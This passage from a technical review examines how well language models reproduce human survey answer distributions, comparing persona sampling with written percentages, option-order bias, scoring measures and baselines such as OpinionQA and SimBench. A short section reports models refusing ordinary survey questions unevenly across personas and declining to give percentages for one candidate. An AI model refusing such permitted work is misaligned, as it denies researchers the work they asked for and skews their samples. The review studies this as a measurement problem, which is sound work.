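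The direct method came closer to the human distribution than persona sampling did in 1,299 cases (77.3%). Closeness was measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far answers would have to move along the scale for the two distributions to match, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Asking directly lowered this distance by 0.107 on average, roughly half the error of persona sampling. It also gave the more accurate average opinion in 72.7% of cases.

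The biggest difference was in the spread. On scales of two to five points, the standard deviation of the simulated people's answers was 0.423 lower than that of real people's, while that of the written percentages was 0.042 higher. In many cases all 20 simulated people gave the same answer. Chance can't explain this, because 20 answers drawn from an 80/20 split would all agree only about 1% of the time.

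Persona sampling did better in some cases where the real group was nearly unanimous, because its answers also varied little. Its errors were harder to predict than the direct method's. Gong and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each method's error from the question's wording and the group. On new questions, the model explained 53% of the variation in the direct method's errors, but for persona sampling it did worse than always guessing the average error.

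This was arguably a weak form of persona sampling, because all 20 simulated people in a case had the same three traits and only random token choice could make them differ. In a fairer test, Jang and colleagues drew 100 real Pew respondents for each of 100 OpinionQA questions, using the survey weights, and described each respondent to GPT-4o by six attributes. This gave the simulated sample the right make-up, but GPT-4o's written percentages were still closer to the real answers than the simulated responses were. Written percentages also beat ordinary persona sampling on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

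The same narrowing appears outside opinion research. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), repeatedly asking a model to name one travel destination produced almost no variety, even at temperature 1, whereas asking once for a distribution yielded 34 or 35 destinations.

Still, the advantage of describing over simulating depends on the model's training. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared the two on nine tasks and found that most general-purpose models were more accurate when they described the population, while models trained on data about human behaviour tended to do better when they simulated it. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulating and last at describing.

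Training can also teach a model to sample answers in stated proportions. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to do this, and on GlobalOpinionQA the gap between the stated and sampled shares fell from 0.26 to 0.03. However, the prompts contained the target percentages, so the training improved how the model samples answers, not how well it predicts opinion.

### When the letters and the percentages disagree

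The percentages a model writes out can favour one answer while the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters favour another. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu and colleagues had three open models predict the answers of people in 66 countries and regions to World Values Survey questions. The most likely answer differed between the two distributions on 37% of questions.

Neither the written percentages nor the letter probabilities were clearly better at picking the public's most common answer. The percentages scored higher overall because their spread across the options was closer to that of real opinion. Normalised entropy measures this spread from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (all options are equally common). Real opinion averaged 0.77. The written percentages were a little too even, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the letter probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

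Liu and colleagues object that a high score for the percentages may describe a distribution the model would never act on, since a model that always takes its most likely token gives the top letter every time. They propose a weighted average of the two:

D = w · D(letters) + (1 − w) · D(percentages)

With w = 0 the result is the written percentages, and with w = 1 it is the letter probabilities. To find w, they minimise the sum of two terms. One is the total variation distance between D and the written percentages. The other is a penalty that applies only when the model's top letter is not the top answer in D:

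λ · max(0, D(best other option) − D(top letter))

A larger λ makes it more important for D to keep the model's own top answer.

Suppose the letter probabilities for options A to D are 0.21, 0.65, 0.10 and 0.04, and the written percentages are 40, 35, 15 and 10. B has the highest letter probability, but A has the highest written percentage. Giving the letter probabilities a weight of w = 0.2 produces a mixture of 0.36, 0.41, 0.14 and 0.09, which puts B first and stays close to the written percentages. A weight just above 0.10 would also have put B first. But Liu and colleagues fit one weight for a whole dataset, which is too high for some questions and too low for others.

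Across six models and three datasets, the mixture raised agreement with the model's top letter from 71.6% to 95.6%. The average distance from human opinion also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338, which means that 5 more answers in every 100 are in the wrong place, though Liu and colleagues call the increase slight. They chose λ using the agreement rate minus the distance, which gives the two equal weight.

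A pollster has no reason to accept that trade-off, because agreement with the model's own top letter doesn't make a forecast more accurate. Someone studying what a model tells its users has no use for the written percentages at all. A distribution can also be as even as real opinion but give its larger shares to the wrong options. The mixture's evenness was 0.73, almost the same as the 0.75 for real opinion in these datasets, but its shares were further from the real ones than the written percentages were.

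The mixture is more useful as a check on suspicious scores. With OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, it moved Mongolia from a surprising second place to tenth. The new country scores also tracked a separate test of cultural knowledge better than the old scores did in 10 of 12 comparisons, although that test covered only 11 of the countries.

### Option order and labels

Letter probabilities partly reflect the letters themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey of facts such as sex, income and employment, to 43 models. They shuffled the answers while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, so that each answer appeared equally often under A. A model that responds only to content would then choose A with probability 1/k on a question with k options. They define the *A-bias* of model m on question q as

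A-bias(m, q) = P(m chooses "A" on q) − 1/k

where P is the average over the different orders. If a model chooses A 40% of the time on questions with four options, its A-bias is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15.

All 43 models had substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with fewer than a few billion parameters, and instruction tuning did not remove it. When the researchers shuffled letters and positions separately in base models, an answer's letter usually mattered more than whether it came first. They suspected this was because "A" often begins English sentences. When they replaced the label B with I, another common opening word, small models favoured I. Less distinctive letters such as R, S and N reduced the label bias somewhat, but the models then relied more on position.

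The standard way to correct for the effect of option order is to ask the question with the options in every order and average each answer's share. If a model gives "yes" a share of 0.7 when it is option A and 0.4 when it is option B, the corrected share is 0.55. Four options have 24 possible orders and six have 720, so for long lists researchers use a random sample of orders.

Averaging removes the tilt towards an answer, but it can leave a distribution flatter than the model's real preference. If a model picks A regardless of content in half of its answers, averaging spreads that half equally over all the options. This may be one reason the corrected answers in this study were close to uniform, which the next section discusses.

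Researchers usually reverse rating scales rather than shuffle them, because options such as "strongly agree" and "disagree" would look strange in a random order. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the scale for half of its samples with a small Phi-3 model. This moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, an effect as large as many real differences between groups. In this case the model favoured options late in the list, so the direction of the bias varies.

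*GYROval* (2026) reports that neither warning a model about the random order nor asking it to reason first solves the problem. It concludes that changing the order is the only workable remedy for services that return only text. Where probabilities are visible, *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes a correction called PriDe that needs less computation. PriDe shuffles the options on a small number of questions to estimate how much the model favors each letter regardless of content, then uses that estimate to adjust the answers to the remaining questions.

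### Refusals

A model may also refuse to answer, and refusals are rarely spread evenly across personas. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to complete a survey on abortion for 8% to 10% of 627 personas in each run. Over three runs, it refused at least once for 75% of personas whose race was "Other" and 8.1% of white personas. Dropping the refusals would make the simulated sample whiter than the researcher designed it to be. Weighting the remaining answers could restore the racial proportions, but it would not recover the missing opinions.

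Models can also refuse to verbalize a distribution. When *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked for percentages on the 2024 presidential candidates, Claude 3 Haiku declined for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump.

How often a model refuses depends on the wording as well as the subject. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) had models judge whether texts were offensive, and several refused more when the prompt did not insist on an answer. Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time under the least insistent wording. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) likewise found that the refusal rate in one question format is a poor guide to the rate in another. Across eight models, 92.3% of answers were valid in one format and 71.9% in a format that made models value one outcome relative to another.

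Leaving out refused questions is simple, but it changes what the average score covers. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) dropped European Social Survey questions that at least one model always refused. These included the two that survey respondents most often declined to answer, one on their left–right position and one on whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. The remaining questions are less sensitive, and a model's score on them may not hold for the dropped ones.

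Detecting refusals also takes care. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) flags any written response that contains a phrase such as "I can't" or is shorter than 50 characters, then checks doubtful cases by hand. Its first version missed some refusals because the models had used a curly apostrophe. The length rule would flag every one-letter answer, so those can be checked against a list of valid letters instead.

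### Choosing a method

Ahnert and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 32 million simulated responses from ten open models. They tested eight methods on American and German election surveys and on seven questions from Pew's panel. Three methods read token probabilities. Three restricted the model's output to a fixed format: one option, reasoning followed by one option, or percentages. In the last two, the model wrote freely and then classified its own text.

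Every prompt described one real respondent, even when it asked for percentages. The researchers then averaged the results over everyone in a group, so the method combines persona sampling with verbalized distributions. Asking for percentages matched group distributions better than asking for a single restricted answer on three of the four surveys. The reduction in total variation distance ranged from 0.108 for the 2017 German election to 0.012 for the 2025 one, whose results were probably too recent to be in the models' training data. On the Pew questions, percentages did slightly worse.

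Restricting the model to a single answer was the safer way to predict what each individual said, and it was also more stable. When the researchers reversed the options or replaced their text with letters, the largest models' single answers had an agreement score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.60 for percentages and 0.27 for ordinary token probabilities. Researchers therefore need to vary the option order when they ask for percentages, just as they need to for letters. Reasoning before answering did not consistently help.

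The choice of method should follow from whom the shares are supposed to describe:

- **The model itself.** Leave the prompt unsteered and read the letter probabilities. If they are hidden, or if the letters receive little of the total probability, collect many complete answers and count them.
- **A group.** Name the group and ask for percentages, adding its real answers to similar questions if any exist.
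- **Individual people**, for follow-up questions or to fill gaps in a survey. Use personas built from real respondents, and compare the spread of their answers with human data before trusting the totals.

In all three cases, the researcher should vary the order of the options and report how many answers were unusable. Scores from different methods shouldn't be ranked together. In Meister and colleagues' results, GPT-4 ranks second when it writes percentages and last when the researchers measure the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters.

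## Scoring the match and setting baselines

For each question, researchers use a formula to turn the human shares and the model's shares into a single number. Different formulas can rank the same models in opposite orders. The scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline, because on the most common scale, from 0 to 1, a model that ignores the question and gives every option an equal share can score above 0.8.

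### The measures

*Total variation distance*, the share of a model's answers that would have to change, is half the sum of the gaps between the human shares P and the model shares Q:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

The formula halves the sum because moving an answer from one option to another changes two shares. The result ranges from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap) and does not depend on the order of the options.

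Many survey questions have ordered options, but total variation distance ignores the order. If every respondent answers "A great deal", a model that always answers "A fair amount" is nearly right and one that always answers "Not at all" is as wrong as possible, yet both have a total variation distance of 1. Santurkar and colleagues used this example to explain why they chose another measure.

The *Wasserstein distance* takes into account how far each answer has to move. If neighbouring options are one step apart, moving a tenth of the answers by two steps costs 0.2. The distance is the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into the other, and it can be calculated from running totals:

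W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|

Here F_P(k) is the share of people who chose option k or an earlier one. With N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1, which occurs when all the humans are at one end of the scale and the model is at the other. The *alignment score* rescales the distance so that 1 is a perfect match, then averages over all the questions:

alignment score = average of [1 − W(P, Q) / (N − 1)]

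Santurkar's team left "Refused" out of the score and compared refusals separately. They placed a final option such as "Neither" at the average position of the other options. On Pew's question about medical AI, "uncomfortable" would be at 1, "comfortable" at 2 and "neither" at 1.5.

The Wasserstein distance and the alignment score both account for the order of the options, but they treat all steps between neighboring options as equal. The step from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts as much as the step from "agree" to "disagree", which many respondents would consider larger. Options such as party names have no order. For those, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* uses total variation distance, which equals the Wasserstein distance when any two different options are a distance of 1 apart.

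*Jensen-Shannon divergence* comes from information theory. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · log₂(P(i) / Q(i))

KL divergence has two drawbacks. It is infinite if the model gives no share at all to an option that some people chose. It also changes when P and Q trade places, which, as *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) points out, could reverse a conclusion about how representative a model is. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M:

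JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores the order of the answer options, which is why *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it inappropriate for agree–disagree scales. The Hellinger distance, √(1 − Σ √(P(i) · Q(i))), also ignores order.

Jensen-Shannon values also tend to look reassuringly small. When two distributions are already close, halving the gap between them cuts the divergence to about a quarter. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) simulated surveys of security experts and found that the models' answers consistently looked closer to the human ones under a Jensen-Shannon score than under a score based on the chi-square statistic.

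The *SimBench score* compares the model's error with that of a uniform answer, U, which gives every option the same share. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, define it for a single question as

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

A perfect match scores 100, a uniform answer scores 0, and any answer further from the public's than that scores below 0. Because the score uses total variation distance, it doesn't account for the order of the answer options.

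### A worked example

Suppose 40% of people choose the first of four ordered options, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. Their running totals are 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 and 1. For a uniform distribution, the running totals are 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. The gaps between the two sets of totals are 0.15, 0.20, 0.15 and 0, which add up to a Wasserstein distance of 0.50. Dividing by 3 gives 0.167, and subtracting that from 1 gives an alignment score of 0.833.

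The total variation distance uses the shares themselves, which differ by 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. Half the sum is 0.20, which is also the denominator of the SimBench score for every model that answers this question. A model that always chooses the first option has a total variation distance of 0.60, so its SimBench score is 100 × (1 − 0.60/0.20), or −200.

| Model's answer (%) | Gaps in running totals | Wasserstein | Alignment score | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | SimBench |
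|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25/25/25/25 | 0.15, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.833 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 100/0/0/0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.667 | 0.60 | 0.396 | −200 |
| 0/100/0/0 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.733 | 0.70 | 0.493 | −250 |
| 35/35/20/10 | 0.05, 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.983 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 75 |

The uniform answer contains no information about the public, yet it gets a much higher alignment score than a model that always picks the public's favourite option. A model may therefore score highly only because it spreads its probability evenly across the options.

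Scores on this question also can't fall below 0.333, which is the score for always choosing the fourth option, the worst possible answer. A model that reversed the public's distribution, giving 10/20/30/40, would score 0.667.

The measures give different rankings for the two models that each always pick a single option. Total variation, Jensen-Shannon and SimBench all give the better score to the model that picks the most popular option. The alignment score is higher for the model that picks the second option, because that option is the median answer and the other answers are closer to it on average. Both rankings are reasonable, because picking the most popular option is better for predicting which option would win a vote, while picking the median is better for estimating roughly where people stand on a scale.

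### Two versions of the SimBench score

Dividing by the uniform answer's error causes trouble when people are almost evenly split. If they split 26/25/25/24, the uniform answer is off by only 0.01, and a model that is off by 0.05 scores −400. If they split exactly evenly, the score is undefined.

Hu and colleagues therefore report a score that divides instead by the uniform answer's average error over the whole dataset. If that average were 0.30, the four models in the example would score 33, −100, −133 and 83. A uniform answer can score above or below 0 on a single question but still averages 0 over the dataset. Even with this less harsh scoring, ten of the 45 models they tested scored below 0.

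Published SimBench scores may not all use the same formula. In *RADIUS*, Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer questions from the General Social Survey as 1,000 people whose profiles came from social science surveys. The average total variation distance was 0.31, against 0.254 for a uniform answer. These averages give a score of −22, but the paper reports −64.7. The researchers probably averaged the scores of individual questions, so a few questions with nearly even human answers pulled the result down.

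### Even answers that look representative

A model that always gives nearly uniform answers will appear to represent whichever group has the most even opinions, even though the model has no bias towards that group. A uniform answer scores 0.833 against the 40/30/20/10 group in the worked example, but only 0.650 against a group that splits 70/20/5/5.

*Entropy* measures this evenness:

H(P) = −Σ P(i) · log₂ P(i)

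Dividing by log₂ N gives the normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1. For 40/30/20/10 it is 0.92.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that much of what earlier studies had interpreted as models representing people's views was explained by models spreading their answers evenly across the options. They tested 43 models and averaged over the order of the options to remove effects such as A-bias, the tendency to choose the option labelled A. After this adjustment, base models of every size had a normalised entropy of about 1 on almost every question, meaning that their answers were close to evenly spread. The entropy of people's answers varies far more from question to question. Americans are split almost equally by sex, for example, but most answer "No" when the census asks whether they have given birth in the past year.

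The instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but all 43 models were closer to a uniform distribution than to the population of the US or any state. GPT-4 came closest to the US population, but its answers were closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Census questions are an odd test for a model that hasn't been assigned a person or group to represent, since it has no sex or income to report. Averaging over answer orders can also make a real preference look weaker. But the pattern also appeared on the opinion questions that Santurkar et al. and Durmus et al. had used, where a group's match with a model rose with the entropy of the group's answers, especially after the order correction.

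This casts doubt on some well-known results. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models best matched people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, and that all models matched widowed people and those over 65 poorly. On the same surveys, the well-matched groups gave the most evenly spread answers in the income, ideology and religion categories, while people over 65 and widowed people gave the least evenly spread answers in the age and marital status categories. The base model ada scored 0.833 for people earning under $30,000 and 0.807 for those earning $100,000 or more, but this difference may be weak evidence of whose writing the model had learned from.

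Larger tuned models departed from the pattern in some respects. Instruction tuning clearly brought answers closer to the census only in models with more than about 70 billion parameters. On the Pew questions, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models did not show the link between a group's entropy and how closely the model matched it, at least before the order correction. These three used the most pre-training compute of the models tested. The study relied on letter probabilities, so its findings may not extend to percentages that a model writes out.

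Written percentages have a similar problem, though, as Mongolia's second place among 66 countries and regions in *Speak vs. Know* suggests. Liu and colleagues also scored a uniform answer against three of the countries, which makes it possible to work out how much the model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, added:

| Country | Model's alignment score | Uniform answer's score | Share of the remaining gap closed |
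|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 46% |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 18% |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 7% |

The last column shows the model's gain over the uniform answer as a share of the largest gain possible. For Mongolia, that is 0.025 out of 0.137. The model's scores for Mongolia and the United States are almost identical, but its gain over the uniform answer is much larger for the United States.

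Mongolia's rank also depended on the model, and was between 8th and 26th for the other five. Of the three open models whose entropy the study reports, OLMo wrote the most even percentages.

### When the average or the top answer is right

Many studies check only whether a model gets the average answer right. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading that can be. It uses a 2010 experiment in which 52 Koreans in their twenties imagined shopping for instant noodles. Each person saw 12 promotions, such as a coupon or a free gift with one of three brands, and said whether they would buy, which brand and how many packs. Ten models then answered the same questions, given the participants' profiles. The data were unpublished, so the models are unlikely to have seen the results.

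The researchers compared the models with simple predictions made from the human answers. One of these pooled the answers to all 12 promotions and predicted that same distribution every time. Another predicted that everyone would buy exactly the average number of packs for that promotion. For the number of packs, the results were:

| Prediction | Error in the average (packs) | Correlation across promotions | Wasserstein distance (packs) |
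|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.726 | 0.540 | 1.810 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.425 | 0.768 | 1.467 |
| Pooled human answers | 0.582 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Everyone buys the average | 0 | 1 | 2.665 |

Of the ten models, Qwen came closest to the average number of packs, and Gemini best predicted which promotions sold more. Both were more than twice as far from the human distributions as the pooled answers, which did not depend on the promotion. Predicting that everyone buys the average gets every average right, but this prediction was further from the human distributions than eight of the ten models were.

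The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at least the gap between their averages, but it can be much larger if the spread is wrong, as it was for Qwen. Gemini's averages were so far off that its distance would have been at least 1.425 even with a realistic spread.

The models did better at matching people's brand choices. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.014 from the human choices, compared with 0.074 for the pooled answers. On whether people would buy at all, no model beat the pooled answers, and four predicted that everyone would buy under every promotion.

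Moon and colleagues acknowledge that the promotions changed behaviour only modestly, which makes the pooled answers unusually hard to beat. Those answers also come from the people whose choices they predict, so a researcher could not use them before running the survey. The experiment is small and concerns purchases, not opinions, but it clearly shows a model that responds sensibly to each situation and still gets the variety of human answers badly wrong.

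Checking whether a model picks the most popular option is a similarly incomplete test. In *RADIUS*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played people described by their film reviews or shopping histories. Across all three kinds of profile, its top option was the public's favourite, or statistically tied with it, on 67% to 77% of the General Social Survey questions, compared with 45% for a bell-shaped distribution generated without reading the question. But the bell-shaped distribution was closer to the public's overall, with a total variation distance of 0.25, compared with 0.31 to 0.38 for the simulated people. The simulated people's answers were too concentrated on one or two options.

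A simulated distribution can also be close to the real one but have a different majority answer. When asked whether they limit how much sugar they eat, 57% of real respondents chose the first option, compared with 34% of simulated ones, yet the Jensen-Shannon divergence was only 0.03. Łajewska and colleagues also tested a model fine-tuned on the World Values Survey. On 21.4% of questions, its total variation distance was below 0.3 but it ranked the wrong option first. Anyone who plans to act on the most common answer should report how often the model gets it right, as well as a distance.

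### Which baselines to print

The choice of baseline can decide whether a model counts as representative, as *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* notes. A study that prints only one can pick the most flattering. Every study should print at least four, calculated with the same formula and on the same questions as the model's score:

- a uniform answer
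- the answers of another human group
- one half of the human sample, scored against the other half
- a simple statistical predictor

The *uniform baseline* can be calculated from the human shares alone, so there is little reason to omit it. It should appear next to each group's or country's score, because a single figure for the whole dataset would not have shown the problem with Mongolia.

A model's score is easier to interpret next to a score for how well one human group matches another. Santurkar and colleagues scored each of 60 American groups against the whole population and found that every group matched it more closely than any of the nine models they tested. Most of the models matched the public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change. The comparison with the 60 groups is slightly unfair to the models, because each group is part of the population it is scored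 against. Comparing two groups that don't overlap, such as the two parties, avoids this problem.

Splitting the human sample shows how much of the distance could be sampling error. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) did this for two psychological scales, one on belief in a just world and one on gut feelings towards European-Americans and African-Americans:

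| Scale | Typical distance between human halves | 95% range between halves | Average distance for the model set-ups | Central 95% of set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just world | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Gut feelings | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.12 |

A Wasserstein distance of 0.07 between model and human answers is more than twice the 0.03 that typically separates two random halves of the human sample. On both scales, some set-ups matched the humans as closely as the halves matched each other, while others were several times further away. A researcher who tried many set-ups and reported only the best could make the match look perfect.

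The gap between the uniform and human baselines also shows how much a model can improve. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), a uniform guess had a Wasserstein distance of about 0.2, while random resamples of the human data were about 0.1 from the full sample. A model that goes from 0.20 to 0.15 has therefore covered half the usable range, although the change looks trivial on a scale from 0 to 1.

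Comparing a language model with a simple statistical predictor shows whether the model is worth using at all. *When Synthetic Users Fail* built several such predictors from half of the human respondents and tested them on the other half. The simplest always predicted the most common answer to the question. A lookup table predicted the most common answer among people with the same demographic traits. The other two were standard statistical models, logistic regression and a random forest, trained on those traits.

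On the General Social Survey, the lookup table correctly predicted 58.9% of individual answers and logistic regression 62.2%. The best of four language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also reached 58.9%. On the World Values Survey, the table got 38.8% right, and the models got between 17.0% and 24.9% when they had to name a single answer. When the same models wrote percentages for the General Social Survey, their overall distributions were very close to the public's, with Jensen-Shannon divergences of 0.011 to 0.023. A study that reported only those divergences would not show that a lookup table could predict individual answers at least as well as the models.

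These predictors use other people's answers to the same question, which a language model may not have, so they are the right comparison for filling gaps in an existing survey. For a question the population has not yet been asked, a fair predictor can use only what was available beforehand, such as an earlier wave of the survey or the average answer in other countries. Even this can be hard to beat, as DeepSeek-R1 did worse than the all-country average in most countries.

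## How close the match is overall, and what instruction tuning changes

Two large studies have seemingly conflicting results on whether instruction tuning improves the match. In the 2023 OpinionQA study, OpenAI's tuned models matched US public opinion less closely than its base models did. In SimBench, released in October 2025, the 16 highest-scoring of 45 models were all tuned. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers obtained the models' answers.

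### OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues took their 1,498 questions from 15 American Trends Panel surveys from 2017 to 2021, on subjects from guns to driverless cars. The members of each of their 60 groups shared one trait, such as an age range, income bracket, religion or party.

The nine models are now several generations old. Four were base models (ada and davinci from OpenAI, j1-grande and j1-jumbo from AI21 Labs) and five were tuned. They ranged from 350 million to 178 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The researchers first measured the models' default answers using the probabilities the models gave to each answer letter.

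No model matched the public as well as even the least typical of the 60 groups did. OpenAI's tuned models did worse than its base models, and the groups they matched best were different. The table gives alignment scores for one base model and three tuned ones:

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-002 (tuned) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned, AI21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 | 0.778 |
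| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 | 0.788 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.758 | 0.692 | 0.813 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.708 | 0.790 |
| Did not finish high school | 0.801 | 0.750 | 0.684 | 0.812 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.716 | 0.789 |

The base model, davinci, matched poorer and less educated people best, while text-davinci-003 matched liberal, wealthy and highly educated people best. But text-davinci-003 scored lower than davinci for every group in the table, including liberals. The drop was about half as large for liberals (0.053) as for the very conservative (0.111).

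One possible reason is the people whose ratings OpenAI used for tuning. OpenAI reported that the raters for an earlier model were mostly young and college-educated, and that almost none were over 65. Santurkar's team notes the resemblance but draws no firm conclusion, because the commercial models' training data are not public. AI21's tuned model kept the pattern of the base models, so tuning doesn't always have this effect. The OpenAI comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 descend from a different base model, code-davinci-002.

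On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave a single option a probability above 0.99. To see whose views these answers matched, the researchers sharpened each group's distribution until nearly all of it fell on the group's most popular answer. The model's answers were closest to the sharpened distributions of liberals and moderates. Comparing only top answers would have made the model look very representative of Democrats, even though it left out the Democrats who disagreed with the majority of their party.

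This concentration alone can lower an alignment score, whatever opinions the model expresses. In the previous section's worked example, a model that split its answers equally among the options scored 0.833, and one that always chose the most popular answer scored 0.667. Base models scored about 0.80 and text-davinci-003 about 0.70, both between those figures, so part of the drop probably reflects how narrowly text-davinci-003 answered rather than which opinions it favored.

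The refusal rates also suggest that the base models spread their probability across the answer options without much regard to content. They gave "Refused" between 13% and 21% of the probability, while text-davinci-003 gave it 2.0% and 1.5% of people chose it. An even split across five options would give it 20%.

Santurkar and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards 22 groups on 500 questions that often divided those groups. They used three prompts, which gave the group's trait as the answer to an earlier survey question, stated it in a short autobiographical statement, or instructed the model to pretend to be a member of the group. For each question, they kept whichever prompt came closest to the group's real answers. This makes the results optimistic, because a researcher without those answers couldn't choose the best prompt.

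Steering modestly improved the match for most models, with ada the exception. The gains were similar for every group, so a model that had matched some groups better than others still did. After steering, davinci scored 0.845 for conservatives and 0.828 for liberals, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.748 and 0.773.

### SimBench

SimBench, which Hu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, covers more than opinion polls. It combines 20 datasets, including OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA, surveys from Africa, Europe and Latin America, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas, choices between lotteries and ratings of jokes. The participants came from more than 130 countries, but only eight of the datasets used representative samples.

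SimBench has 7,167 cases about all the participants in a dataset and 6,343 about groups that share one trait. Every prompt names the population, for example "You are from the United States", so the test measures predictions about that population rather than the model's default answers. The researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters from base models and asked instruction-tuned models to write percentages.

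These are some of the scores, on the scale where equal shares earn 0:

| Model | Type | SimBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | tuned | 40.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | tuned | 34.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | tuned | 34.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | tuned | 28.40 |
| OLMo-2 32B | base | 15.90 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | base | 13.34 |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | tuned | −21.36 |

The best-scoring model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025 and is now old. It misplaced about 19 of every 100 answers, compared with 35 for a baseline that gives every answer option an equal share. Most models did much worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 34 of the 45 scoring below 20, including ten that did worse than the baseline.

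Larger models generally scored higher, and each tenfold increase in size added a similar number of points. The tuned versions of Llama 3.1 scored −0.15 with 8 billion parameters, 16.56 with 70 billion and 28.40 with 405 billion, which is about 16 to 18 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, further gains from size alone soon require impractically large models. The trend has exceptions, such as Gemma 3, whose tuned 27-billion-parameter version did no better than the one with 12 billion.

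In a narrower test, however, two smaller models outscored larger ones from the same family. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) ran 30 tests on twelve models and scored each model on simulation quality. GPT-4.1-Mini scored 60.96, while the larger GPT-4.1 scored 50.36. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite beat Gemini-2.5-Flash by five points. Researchers therefore can't assume that the largest model in a family is best for a particular subject.

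In both studies, letting a model reason at length before it answered made little difference to its score. In SimBench, more reasoning raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 27.77 to 28.99 and lowered that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 40.80 to 39.46. Instructing GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its score by 1.4 points. In the security study, GPT-5 scored 59.07 with medium reasoning and 60.02 with minimal reasoning. Hu and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning is too rational to resemble people's quick judgements, but they did not test this.

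The kind of task mattered more. Models did best on survey questions about opinions and attitudes, where the top scores on OpinionQA were about 60. They did worse on questions that asked people to choose between lotteries or decide whom a driverless car should spare. On questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy theories, and on ratings of jokes, even the best models were often less accurate than assuming that people chose every answer equally often. Hu's team blames training that discourages models from expressing objectionable views. That could explain the results on manipulativeness and conspiracy theories, but it fits the jokes less well.

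Predicting a group's answers was harder than predicting everyone's. On the same questions, the scores of five leading models fell by between 1.3 and 4.6 points when the prompt named a group. The drop was largest for groups defined by religious practice (9.9 points) and smallest for men and women (1.2 points), with political groups at about 5 points. The researchers had picked the questions on which groups differed most, so the drop on other questions is probably smaller.

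Hu and colleagues also found that SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, 0.71 with users' ratings of chatbots and 0.48 with scores on a mathematics competition. They conclude that simulating people depends on broad knowledge. This is plausible, but the comparison used only eight models. With so few, a correlation of 0.94 is compatible with a true value from about 0.70 to 0.99, and this range overlaps with those for the other two measures.

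### Where tuning helps and where it hurts

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and sorted the questions by how evenly people's answers were spread. Where people nearly agreed, the tuned version scored up to 40 points higher. Its advantage shrank steadily as opinion became more divided. The advantage disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes-or-no question means a split of roughly 76 to 24, and the base version did better on questions more divided than that.

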